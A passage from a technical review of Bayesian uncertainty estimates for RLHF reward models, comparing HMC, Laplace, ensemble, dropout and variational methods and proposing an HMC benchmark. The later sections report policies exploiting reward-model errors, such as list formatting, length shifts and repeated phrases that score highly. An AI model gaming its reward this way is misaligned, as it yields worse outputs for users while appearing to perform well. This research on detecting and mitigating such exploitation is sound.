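| Laplace approximation | 91.9% | −0.317 | 89.4% | −0.283 |
| Plain minibatch Langevin | 86.7% | −0.370 | 89.9% | −0.289 |
| Sahin and colleagues | 92.1% | −0.264 | 90.6% | −0.254 |

Their sampler did best in this comparison, but temperature scaling closed most of the gap in log probability with only one extra parameter. Their convergence proof also doesn't cover the sampler they ran. The proof requires a step-size rule based on quantities that are hard to determine for large models, so they instead used the optimizer AdamW and added Gaussian noise after each update. Even where the proof applies, its measure of convergence can indicate a good result when separate modes have the wrong weights.

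Sahin and colleagues also measured the gradient noise. With minibatches of four questions, the sizes of the errors resembled draws from a distribution with infinite variance, and the errors grew with distance from the final weights. The true variance must be finite, since there are only 4,957 training questions, but a few extreme batches could disrupt samplers such as SGHMC, which need a reliable estimate of the noise.

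The benefit of sampling adapters depends on the amount of data. Samplawski and colleagues trained adapters on nested subsets of one dataset. The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than ordinary training when there was little data, but all the methods converged to similar results as the data grew. Both studies tested question answering. No one seems to have published an HMC run over the adapters, or even the head, of a large language reward model.

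### What frozen features leave out

Running HMC only on the head treats the features as known. The Laplace approximation does the same when applied only to the head, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes its distribution over all earlier layers as a single point. If two responses have identical features, every sample gives them the same reward, so the estimated uncertainty about the difference in reward is zero. For example, if the features don't capture whether a citation is genuine, the estimated uncertainty will be zero for two responses that differ only in whether their citation is real or invented.

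The head's uncertainty is also a poor indicator of whether the features are good. Under the Gaussian approximation, the variance of a reward gap is zᵀH⁻¹z. Multiplying it by σ(1 − σ) and summing over the training pairs gives at most 4,096, the number of features. With 80,000 pairs and σ(1 − σ) around 0.2, the typical standard deviation is therefore at most about 0.5. For features that predict nothing, σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 and the limit is similar, at 0.45. Yet *RewardUQ* found that the size and initialization of the underlying model, which affect the features, had the largest effect on performance.

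Training the features on the same comparisons makes the problem worse, because the developer then uses the data twice. The features have already adapted to separate the training pairs, so the head fits those pairs too easily. Brown and colleagues added their label-free tasks partly because they feared that features trained only on a few rankings would overfit. Their safety bounds also assume good features, and they leave detecting missing features to future work. Fitting the head on comparisons not used to train the features would avoid using the data twice.

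A linear head can't represent two competing explanations either. When the distribution over w is log-concave, the distribution of any reward gap wᵀz is too, so it has a single peak. Sampling the head therefore can't reproduce the earlier example, where the gap was near 2 in one mode and near −1 in the other.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much of a network needs sampling. On about 50 data points, running HMC on only the first hidden layer of a small network gave much the same uncertainty as running it on all the weights and was about seven times faster. They then trained networks on standard regression datasets and used HMC to sample only the weights with the largest absolute values. As they sampled more weights, predictions improved at first and then levelled off. But when the test data came from a range missing from the training data, sampling more weights eventually made predictions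 worse.

These results support sampling part of a network, but not necessarily the last layer. On CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues used a variational approximation on a larger network. Ordinary training gave an average log probability of −0.187, and a distribution over the output layer alone gave −0.189. Extending the distribution to include the last block of layers improved the average to −0.168, but extending it to the whole network lowered it to −0.214. Some of these differences may come from the approximation.

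Sampling the last block of a language reward model would take much more computation than sampling its head, because every token passes through the block. In a model with 32 blocks, each full-data gradient would take about five minutes if the developer stored the block's inputs. The developer could instead train several language models from different starting points and sample a head on each. This would include some of the uncertainty about the features, but each model would need its own training run and its own forward pass for every response.

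## Cheaper estimates of reward uncertainty and how to check them

Most developers who estimate reward uncertainty either train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ, or train one and estimate how far its weights could move without making it fit the data much worse. Both approaches take far less computation than running HMC on a whole network because they replace the posterior with something simpler.

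The table compares the common methods for a reward model built on a language model. A pass is one run of the language model over a prompt and response, and K is the number of ensemble members.

| Method | Training | Scoring one response | What replaces the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| K whole models | K full runs | K passes | K points |
| K LoRA adapters | K adapter runs | K passes | K points, original weights fixed |
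| K heads | Features once, then K small fits | 1 pass | K points, features fixed |
| Laplace approximation, head | Features once, then 1 small fit | 1 pass | One Gaussian, features fixed |
| Laplace approximation, adapter | 1 adapter run, plus gradients for the curvature | 1 pass forward and 1 backward | One Gaussian around one fit |
| Dropout before the last layer | 1 run | 1 pass | Random deletion of features |
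| Variational last layer | 1 run | 1 pass | Best fit from a simple family |
| Mean and variance output | 1 run | 1 pass | Nothing |

### Ensembles

Ensembles are the most common method, according to *RewardUQ*. The members start from different random seeds and sometimes train on resampled copies of the data. Their average score is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation of their scores is the uncertainty.

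A standard deviation estimated from a few ensemble members is noisy. Even if the members were independent draws from a Gaussian posterior, the estimate with K members would have a relative error of about 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 35% for five members and 16% for twenty.

The ensemble members are not posterior draws, though. If the loss has a single minimum, as it does for a linear head with an L2 penalty, every run ends at the same weights and the spread is zero. *RewardUQ* trains heads with two hidden layers and penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. Suppose a linear model with Gaussian noise has this kind of penalty, its starting weights are drawn from a prior with variance 1/λ, and the data add curvature A in some direction. The posterior variance in that direction is 1/(A + λ), but the variance across members is λ/(A + λ)². The two are equal where the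 data add no curvature (A = 0). Where A is 99 times λ, the ensemble's standard deviation is a tenth of the posterior's. Resampling the data for each member restores some of the missing spread.

*RewardUQ* also penalizes the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This limits the arbitrary constant in the rewards, which would otherwise inflate the spread.

Sharing weights between ensemble members saves computation but makes the members more alike. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier comparisons in which adapter ensembles worked about as well as ensembles of whole models for picking the best of several responses, while ensembles of heads helped little. Other researchers found the members of plain adapter ensembles too similar and added a penalty to keep them different.

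### One fit with a Gaussian around it

Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to all the LoRA weights of a reward model with 70 million parameters. They trained the adapter as usual to get weights θ*, computed a covariance Σ from the curvature there, and treated the reward as linear in the weights nearby. If g is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to the adapter weights, then

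Var(r) = gᵀΣg.

They subtracted a multiple of this variance, or of its square root, from the reward to discourage overoptimization. Computing g requires a backward pass for every response scored. The adapter mentioned earlier has 4.48 million weights, so its full Σ would have 2 × 10¹³ entries. Larger models therefore need a compressed version.

Yang and colleagues also put a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble. They assumed that the n members' errors are independent, so the average reward has variance (1/n²)ΣΛᵢ, where Λᵢ is member i's variance. This formula leaves out the disagreement between members and shrinks towards zero as members are added. Treating the ensemble as a mixture of Gaussians would give a variance equal to the average of the Λᵢ plus the variance of the members' rewards. If two members estimate a reward gap as 2 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the first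 formula gives a standard deviation of 0.21 and the mixture gives 1.53.

### Dropout

Dropout deletes random features during training, and Monte Carlo dropout continues to delete them while scoring. Each random deletion gives a slightly different reward, and the spread serves as the uncertainty. For a linear head that drops each feature with probability q and rescales the rest, the variance of a reward is

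(q/(1 − q)) Σ wᵢ²φᵢ².

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula, so if a developer collects ten times as much data and the fitted weights stay the same, the posterior narrows but the dropout spread doesn't change. A developer can tune q to give the spread a sensible overall size, but a single setting can't make the spread wide for unfamiliar responses and narrow for familiar ones.

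### Models that output their own variance

Some reward models output a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of preferring A to B as the average of σ(z) over a Gaussian z with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². The model can be trained on ordinary comparisons alone.

*RewardUQ* classes this variance as aleatoric, meaning noise in the judgements, because its only effect on the likelihood is to flatten the logistic curve. A reward gap of 1 without noise and a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 2.76 both give A about a 73% chance of being preferred. We can't distinguish these cases from labels for that pair alone, however many we collect. If raters do disagree about a response, s would stay large even with unlimited data.

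Sun and colleagues tested their model on both kinds of uncertainty. As they reversed more of the training labels, the model's uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as it should with label noise. The uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The uncertainty measure is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, rather than s itself. For two responses with the same s, the overlap is exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8s²)), so a response with a middling reward counts as more uncertain than one with an extreme reward. The model may simply have given unfamiliar text middling scores.

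The model predicted well for the amount of compute it used. Its accuracy averaged 79.8% across the four categories of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 80.3% for an ensemble of five models and 78.2% for a single ordinary model.

### Two variational reward models from 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* computes the reward as a sum of products aₖvₖ. The activations aₖ depend on the response, all responses share the weights vₖ, and neither can be negative. Priors favour values near zero, so that most factors switch off. Training fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible family for positive numbers, to each quantity by maximizing

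E_q[log likelihood] − η KL(q ‖ prior),

where q is the fitted distribution and the KL term measures its distance from the prior. At η = 1 this is the standard variational objective. Any other value is equivalent to tempering the likelihood at temperature η. The language model underneath still has a single setting of its weights.

The table gives accuracies for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 pairs.

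| Test set | Ordinary | Ensemble | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, same source | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

With a newer Gemma model of similar size, the gains over the ordinary model shrank to between 2.7 and 4.0 points. Fine-tuning an already strong 8-billion-parameter reward model this way raised its RewardBench score from 93.1 to 93.6. On pairs where the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

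These results substantially improve the reward itself, at least for the weaker models. They don't show that the fitted distributions have the right width, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Pushing most factors to zero might have produced the same gains without any uncertainty estimate.

The other model puts a distribution on the preference probability instead of the weights. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, place example comparisons in the prompt, and the model outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that one response beats another. The distribution has a mean μ and a concentration τ, and a higher τ makes it narrower. Accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, compared with 70.2% for a conventional reward model. The model also adapts to new preferences.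 When Hong and colleagues reversed some of the 64 examples, the share of the model's choices that followed the reversed preference differed from the share of reversed examples by 0.076 on average.

The concentration τ is harder to interpret as uncertainty. Hong and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior, the loss for a single pair is lowest at

τ = 2 + N/λ,

where λ is a training setting. With their chosen λ of 0.1 and eight examples, τ is 82, as if 80 raters had judged that very pair. Repeating the calculation with divided labels changes μ but not τ. A network flexible enough to reach the minimum would therefore output the same τ for every pair, familiar or not. Any differences in τ between pairs come from the network falling short of that minimum.

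### What *RewardUQ* measured

*RewardUQ* used one procedure to compare four methods: 20 small heads, 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, 20 dropout masks and a Bayesian linear head. The dropout method computes its reward by comparing the probability a fine-tuned language model assigns to a response with the probability the original model assigns to it.

The researchers tuned every method on UltraFeedback, the dataset of about 62,000 pairs, then trained on the two larger datasets. They started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion that another group had already trained as reward models. The adapters and the dropout method took more computation, so the researchers used them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They ran the final test on RewardBench.

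Each method gives a reward r and an uncertainty u, and the interval for the reward is r ± βu. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Its ranking score is

CT/(w + α(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + αw),

where w is the accuracy, CT is the share of pairs that the model ranks confidently and correctly, CF is the share it ranks confidently and wrongly, and α is 0.2.

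Two further measures test calibration. The expected calibration error groups pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often that preference occurred. The version for bounds counts only violations, such as a lower bound above the observed frequency. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would therefore get a perfect score, and only the ranking score would penalize them for being too wide to be informative.

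The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. Both methods keep the language model frozen, and they did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose model, they fell behind the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. Larger models scored better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration errors were typically below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds, but bound errors for the ensemble of heads rose sharply on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model.

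*RewardUQ* concludes that model size and initialization matter most. This is plausible, but the ranking score depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is 80% accurate, with 50% of pairs confidently right and 5% confidently wrong, scores 0.46. A model with 90% accuracy and zero-width intervals, which counts as confident about every pair, scores 0.62. A better initialization can therefore raise the score without improving the uncertainty estimates.

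Comparing separate intervals also ignores the errors that the two responses share. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the gap between the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Yet with β = 1, the intervals overlap until the gap exceeds 2. Computing the gap within each ensemble member, and then the spread of those gaps, accounts for the shared errors.

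The Bayesian head differs from a true Laplace approximation in two ways. First, its Hessian omits the factor σ(1 − σ) to save computation. This factor is at most 1/4, so where the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviation is at most half the Laplace value. Second, the fit and the Hessian imply different priors, because the fit adds the penalty to a loss averaged over pairs, while the Hessian adds it to a sum. As the formulas are written, with λ = 0.01 and 62,000 pairs, the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.04 in the fit and 10 in the Hessian. The method's high ranking is therefore weak evidence for or against Laplace approximations in general.

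*RewardUQ* did not include any form of MCMC, so it can't show which method comes closest to the posterior. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) can't show this either. It compares its own method with six model-based ones, including dropout and ensembles, and eight that build intervals without a posterior. It measures prediction error on the half of the test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty, and that result would not change if every uncertainty were multiplied by ten.

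Zhou and Biyik compared their last-layer NUTS runs with a Laplace approximation over all the weights, so the two methods estimated different posteriors.

### Why held-out labels can't settle the question

A method can be well calibrated on held-out comparisons and still be far from the posterior. One reason is that the predicted probability of a single label depends only on the average preference probability. Suppose one method puts A's chance of winning at exactly 70%, and another gives equal weight to 50% and 90%. Both predict 70% on average, so with one label per pair their calibration is identical, no matter how many pairs there are. Two independent raters per pair would begin to distinguish the methods, because the first predicts that both raters choose A 49% of the time and the second predicts 53%.

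The other reason is that held-out pairs usually resemble the training pairs. Take a reward with one weight for length and one for citations, and suppose that in every collected pair the longer response has proportionally more citations. As in Odgers and colleagues' example, the data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so the posterior variance is 0.01 in the sum direction and 1 in the difference direction. A method that gives 0.01 in both directions makes the same predictions as the correct posterior on every held-out pair. For a pair that differs by one unit of length and not at all in citations, the correct standard deviation is 0.71, but the method gives 0.1.

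Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, using networks small enough to run HMC on. They fitted a curve with no training data between −1 and 1, and HMC gave wide uncertainty in that gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate method, gave the same average curve with far less uncertainty. Yet it assigned the test data a higher log probability (−0.25 against HMC's −0.42) because the true curve happened to lie near the average. On a second dataset, HMC and SGHMC intervals both covered 86% of outcomes, although the SGHMC intervals were 46% wider on average.

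The error can also go the other way, with held-out scores favoring intervals that are too wide. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to 100 points using a model that wrongly assumed constant noise. The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. They then widened an accurate approximation step by step, and the held-out log probability kept improving. The best-scoring version had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which was about five times as wide as the exact one and included zero. The extra width in the slope compensated for the noise that the model left out.

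That compensation may be welcome to a developer who only wants good predictions on similar pairs, but it is a problem for one who reads the spread as a sign of missing data and buys labels or penalizes rewards based on it.

### HMC as the reference

An approximate method can be tested directly by comparing it with samples from the posterior itself. A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference did this for classifiers and regression networks, using HMC samples as the reference. Under the rules on its website, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), entrants had to use the same network architecture as the HMC run, since a different architecture would have a different posterior. The organizers later released the samples and the scoring script. According to *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the competition received hundreds of submissions, and every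 winning entry used an approximation that covered several modes of the posterior.

Izmailov and colleagues had already measured closeness to HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of inputs on which HMC and the other method favour the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over inputs. An ensemble of 50 networks was closer to HMC than SGLD or SGHMC were in total variation on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and in agreement on corrupted ones.

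*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) used the released HMC samples and found that several approximations around a single mode, including dropout, were closer to HMC in total variation than a deep ensemble was. Combining several such approximations from separate training runs generally brought them closer still. In earlier tests on small networks by Yao and colleagues, SGHMC was the closest to HMC, and ensembles were unreliable because their members sometimes converged to nearly the same solution.

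The reference has errors too. The three CIFAR-10 chains often gave different predictions for the same corrupted image, so small differences between methods on those images mean little.

### A test for reward models

Bajgar and colleagues have used exact samples as a yardstick for rewards inferred from demonstrations. A similar test for rewards fitted to comparisons could run on one accelerator:

1. **Fix a small model.** Compute features for 5,000 comparisons with a frozen language model, compress them to 64 numbers per response, and add a head with one hidden layer of 32 tanh units. This head has 2,112 weights. Write down a single prior and likelihood for every method to use.
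2. **Sample it thoroughly.** Run 16 HMC chains from separately trained heads. Require R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400 for the reward gaps. If a gradient takes a millisecond and a trajectory takes 1,000 leapfrog steps, 1,000 draws per chain take about four and a half hours.
3. **Measure the reference's own error.** Split the chains into two groups and compare them with each other. No method can be expected to match HMC more closely than HMC matches itself.
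4. **Fit the cheaper methods.** Use the same comparisons, head and prior, and divide the L2 penalty by n if the loss is an average.
5. **Compare predictions on new pairs.** Include held-out pairs, pairs from another source, and responses that a system produced by optimizing against the reward.

With two possible outcomes, total variation is just the average absolute difference between the predicted preference probabilities. Agreement is the share of pairs on which both methods favour the same response. A rank correlation between the standard deviations of the reward gaps then shows whether the method identifies the same pairs as uncertain. These invented numbers show why the sizes of the standard deviations need checking as well:

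| Pair | HMC probability | Method's probability | HMC standard deviation | Method's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Total variation is only 0.04, agreement is 75%, and the rank correlation is 1, but the method's standard deviations are 2.5 to 4 times too small. That might be acceptable for choosing which pairs to label, which depends on the order of the standard deviations, but a penalty on uncertain rewards would be much too weak unless the developer rescaled it.

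If the HMC chains never cross between modes, the reference is biased in favour of ensembles. Both then weight each mode by how often training ends in it, so they can agree even when both are wrong. Running the same test on a linear head avoids this problem, because its posterior has only one mode.

The test's main weakness is its scale. The small head has more than two comparisons per weight, while a reward model with 8 billion weights and 80,000 comparisons has one for every 100,000 weights, so the prior and the training procedure matter far more in the full model. The conflicting results for SGHMC on small networks and on CIFAR-10 suggest that rankings may not carry over. Repeating the test with larger heads would show whether the ranking is stable, but even a head with 500,000 weights is 16,000 times smaller than the full model. The test is therefore better at ruling methods out than at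 confirming them, because a developer has little reason to trust a method on a whole language model if it gets the uncertainty badly wrong on a head with 2,112 weights.

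## What posterior samples change when a reward model is used

Posterior samples can change which responses a system learns to give and which comparisons a developer pays raters to label. To train the system with them, the developer needs a rule that combines each response's sampled scores into one number. The common rules differ mainly in how much weight they give to rare, low-scoring samples.

### Turning samples into one score

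In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to maximize

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, called the policy, and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. Under the best policy, each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β).

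This objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who wants only the highest expected value can replace r with its posterior mean and ignore the spread. If the prior and likelihood are right, the posterior mean alone prevents one kind of overoptimization, because the response with the highest posterior mean is, on average, as good as its score predicts. A single fitted model doesn't guarantee this, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours responses whose errors are positive.

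Pessimistic rules also lower the score where the samples disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by imagining an adversary who can replace the posterior over a response's reward with any other distribution, at a price of β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is the effective reward:

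r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The expectation is over posterior samples, and low rewards dominate it when β is small. Three rules that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested on ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* are special cases of r̃. As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean, and as β shrinks to zero, the lowest sampled reward. For a Gaussian posterior, r̃ equals the mean minus variance/(2β).

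Suppose β = 1 and there are five samples. Response A scores 2 under all of them. Response B scores 4 under four samples and −4 under the fifth.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.4 | B |
| Effective reward | 2 | −2.4 | A |
| Mean minus variance/2β | 2 | −4.0 | A |
| Lowest sample | 2 | −4 | A |
| Any rule, fifth sample missing | 2 | 4 | B |

For B, the average of exp(−r) is (4e⁻⁴ + e⁴)/5, or about 10.9, and almost all of it comes from the fifth sample. If a sampler never visits the region that sample came from, all its samples give B a reward of 4 and show no uncertainty about it.

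At β = 1, A wins whenever the posterior gives B's bad outcome a probability above about 0.21%. At exactly that probability, 400 independent samples will miss the outcome 42% of the time, so an effective sample size that is ample for estimating a mean can be too small for this rule. At β = 10, the threshold rises to 18%. The bad region is then easy to find, but the sampler also has to give it roughly the right weight, which many short chains may fail to do.

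The variance rule can penalize too heavily. At β = 0.5 it gives B a score of −10.4, far below any sampled reward, while the effective reward is −3.2. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because a variance estimated from a few members is noisy and finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate. By contrast, with 400 independent samples from a Gaussian posterior, the variance estimate has a relative error of only 7%.

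Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule that rewards uncertainty. They treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and average it over the posterior, which leads to the score β log E[exp(r/β)] and gives B a 3.8. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't require pessimism. The posterior supplies the distribution of rewards, but the developer still has to decide how cautious to be, and the β that sets this caution can differ from the β in the training objective.

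### A common baseline

All these rules assume that the samples share a zero point. Comparisons don't determine this, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that medians and minimums are meaningless if each reward model has a different constant. Suppose the fifth sample adds 10 to every response to the prompt. A's scores become 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and B's become 4, 4, 4, 4 and 6. The comparisons are unaffected, but the effective rewards are now 2.2 for A and 4.2 for B, so B wins.

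Scoring responses relative to a reference response fixes this, but the choice of reference can decide which response wins. If A is the reference, A scores 0 and B has an effective reward of −4.4, so A wins. If B is the reference, B scores 0 and A scores −1.8, so B wins. A pessimistic rule favours the reference because the reference's uncertainty cancels. A typical response from the starting model is a sensible reference, since users would get something like it without further training.

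### Ensembles and their shared errors

Most of the evidence that pessimism reduces overoptimization comes from ensembles. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labeled the training pairs for smaller reward models and later scored the responses those models selected. The team trained ensembles of five smaller models that differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

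They first tested best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, with n up to 12,500. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The variance penalty and the lowest-score rule showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. An exact posterior mean under the right likelihood shouldn't overoptimize on average, but averaging five networks trained as if every label were reliable doesn't give that mean.

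The second test used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains the policy itself. The pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, this took a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which also used a larger model as the judge, reports that one reward model with three linear heads did about as well under PPO as three separate models.

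Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models had almost identical accuracy on held-out pairs. But when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time on both the summarization and the dialogue task.

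Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs did best. On summarization with the largest reward models, responses chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's responses 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for five fine-tunings of one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even the best ensembles didn't stop the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was general quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so the errors don't show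 up as disagreement between them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both results. If a reward model overestimates a response by 2, the best policy for that model makes the response e^(2/β) times too likely compared with correctly scored ones. That is a factor of 7 at β = 1 and about 500 million at β = 0.1. Averaging n independently trained reward models brings the policy's true reward closer to that of a policy trained on the models' expected reward, which includes any bias they share. The gap shrinks as 1/√n. Similarly, drawing more posterior samples reduces noise in the estimate of the posterior mean but doesn't correct an error in the posterior mean itself.

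### Penalties from a Bayesian reward model

Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace approximation in nearly the same set-up, with the same 7-billion-parameter judge. They generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score started to fall when n was large. Penalizing the variance reduced the fall about as much as penalizing the standard deviation. Combining the approximation with an ensemble improved the results further.

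A PPO run without an uncertainty penalty shows why optimization needs this warning. One response kept repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality", and the small reward model gave it 7.1 while the gold model gave it −0.9.

Uncertainty can also enter through the KL penalty. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten copies of a 2-billion-parameter reward model on about 50,000 pairs, and the copies' scores for the same answer varied widely. They proposed multiplying the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward, so that the policy stays close to its original behaviour where the reward is uncertain and can move more freely elsewhere. The effective reward instead makes uncertain responses less likely than they would be under the mean reward.

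Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) ran a larger test in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained 80 policies with each method and scored them with a separate reward model. For GPT-2 with the ten-model ensemble, the average scores were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the new method. The new method reduced the variance between training runs from 0.076 to 0.012 and the share of policies that scored below the starting model from 29% to 5%.

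This is useful evidence for a developer who can do only one training run, but it provides little evidence about heavy optimization. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, those percentages imply that training raised the average by only 0.15 to 0.18, about half the standard deviation between ordinary runs. The paper's other six experiments use a language model to generate an interval of scores that represents disagreement among people, and define the true reward as the interval's midpoint. They therefore don't test uncertainty from limited data.

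### Choosing which comparisons to buy

A developer can also use posterior samples to decide which pairs to label. If every sample gives A a 50% chance of beating B, a label can't show which samples are right. If half of the samples give A a 90% chance and half give it a 10% chance, the average is still 50%, but one label provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested ways of choosing which pairs of summaries to label, using ensembles of a 417-million-parameter model. At each step, the program drew 16 candidate pairs and chose one to label, up to a total of 4,096. None of these three rules beat random choice: picking the pair on which the ensemble members disagreed most, the pair with the most even prediction, or the pair that a randomly picked member rated highest.

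To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human labels and used it to generate new labels, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. The ensemble's average predictions on human data had been well calibrated, but the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. If so, running HMC on a reward head wouldn't help much, because every sample would share the same pretrained features.

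The result doesn't rule out active selection. The program could only choose from existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving note that creating new ones might be more informative. Cercola and colleagues later reported gains from a Laplace approximation on a much smaller model. The benefit evidently depends on how well the samples identify the model's errors, so a developer should compare any selection rule with random choice before relying on it.

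### A case for ignoring uncertainty

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can do well without estimating uncertainty. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the starting model, and receives a label for which is better. It then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the policy that is best for that single estimate. The total shortfall from the best policy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, the same rate that methods with an uncertainty bonus achieve.

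The KL penalty makes this possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward function gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the starting model. The policy therefore keeps trying every response that the starting model might give, and the new labels correct its mistakes.

The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers, and that the penalized objective is what the developer wants. A second theorem covers learning from a fixed dataset and also requires the data to cover the starting model's responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its bound on the number of comparisons contains the factor

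(6/β) e^(2/β + 1),

which is about 120 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. The accompanying simulations used six possible responses, a small linear reward and β = 1. The greedy method did slightly worse there than methods that use uncertainty, though at a similar rate.

This result weakens the case for posterior sampling when a developer collects fresh labels throughout training and keeps the policy close to its starting point. It is much less relevant when a policy is trained hard against a fixed reward model, which is when overoptimization appears. At small β the bounds are too loose to be informative, and nobody labels the new responses that exploit the model's errors.

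### Responses unlike the training data

Optimization moves a policy towards responses that the training pairs don't cover, where averaging predictions over even an exact posterior can give bad results. In earlier work, HMC did worse than an ordinary network on heavily corrupted images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced much of this problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined (*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, 2021).

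In the simplest example, the training images are handwritten digits whose edge pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights attached to those pixels don't affect the training predictions, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the edges of a test image, each posterior sample multiplies that noise by random weights. Ordinary training with an L2 penalty pushes those weights towards zero, so the trained model ignores the noise. Deep ensembles ignore it too, since each member is trained this way.

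The same thing happens in any direction in which the training inputs don't vary. Izmailov and colleagues added noise to test images along the 50 directions that varied least in the training data. This lowered the accuracy of the HMC average but barely affected the ordinary network. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of corruption and hurt with others.

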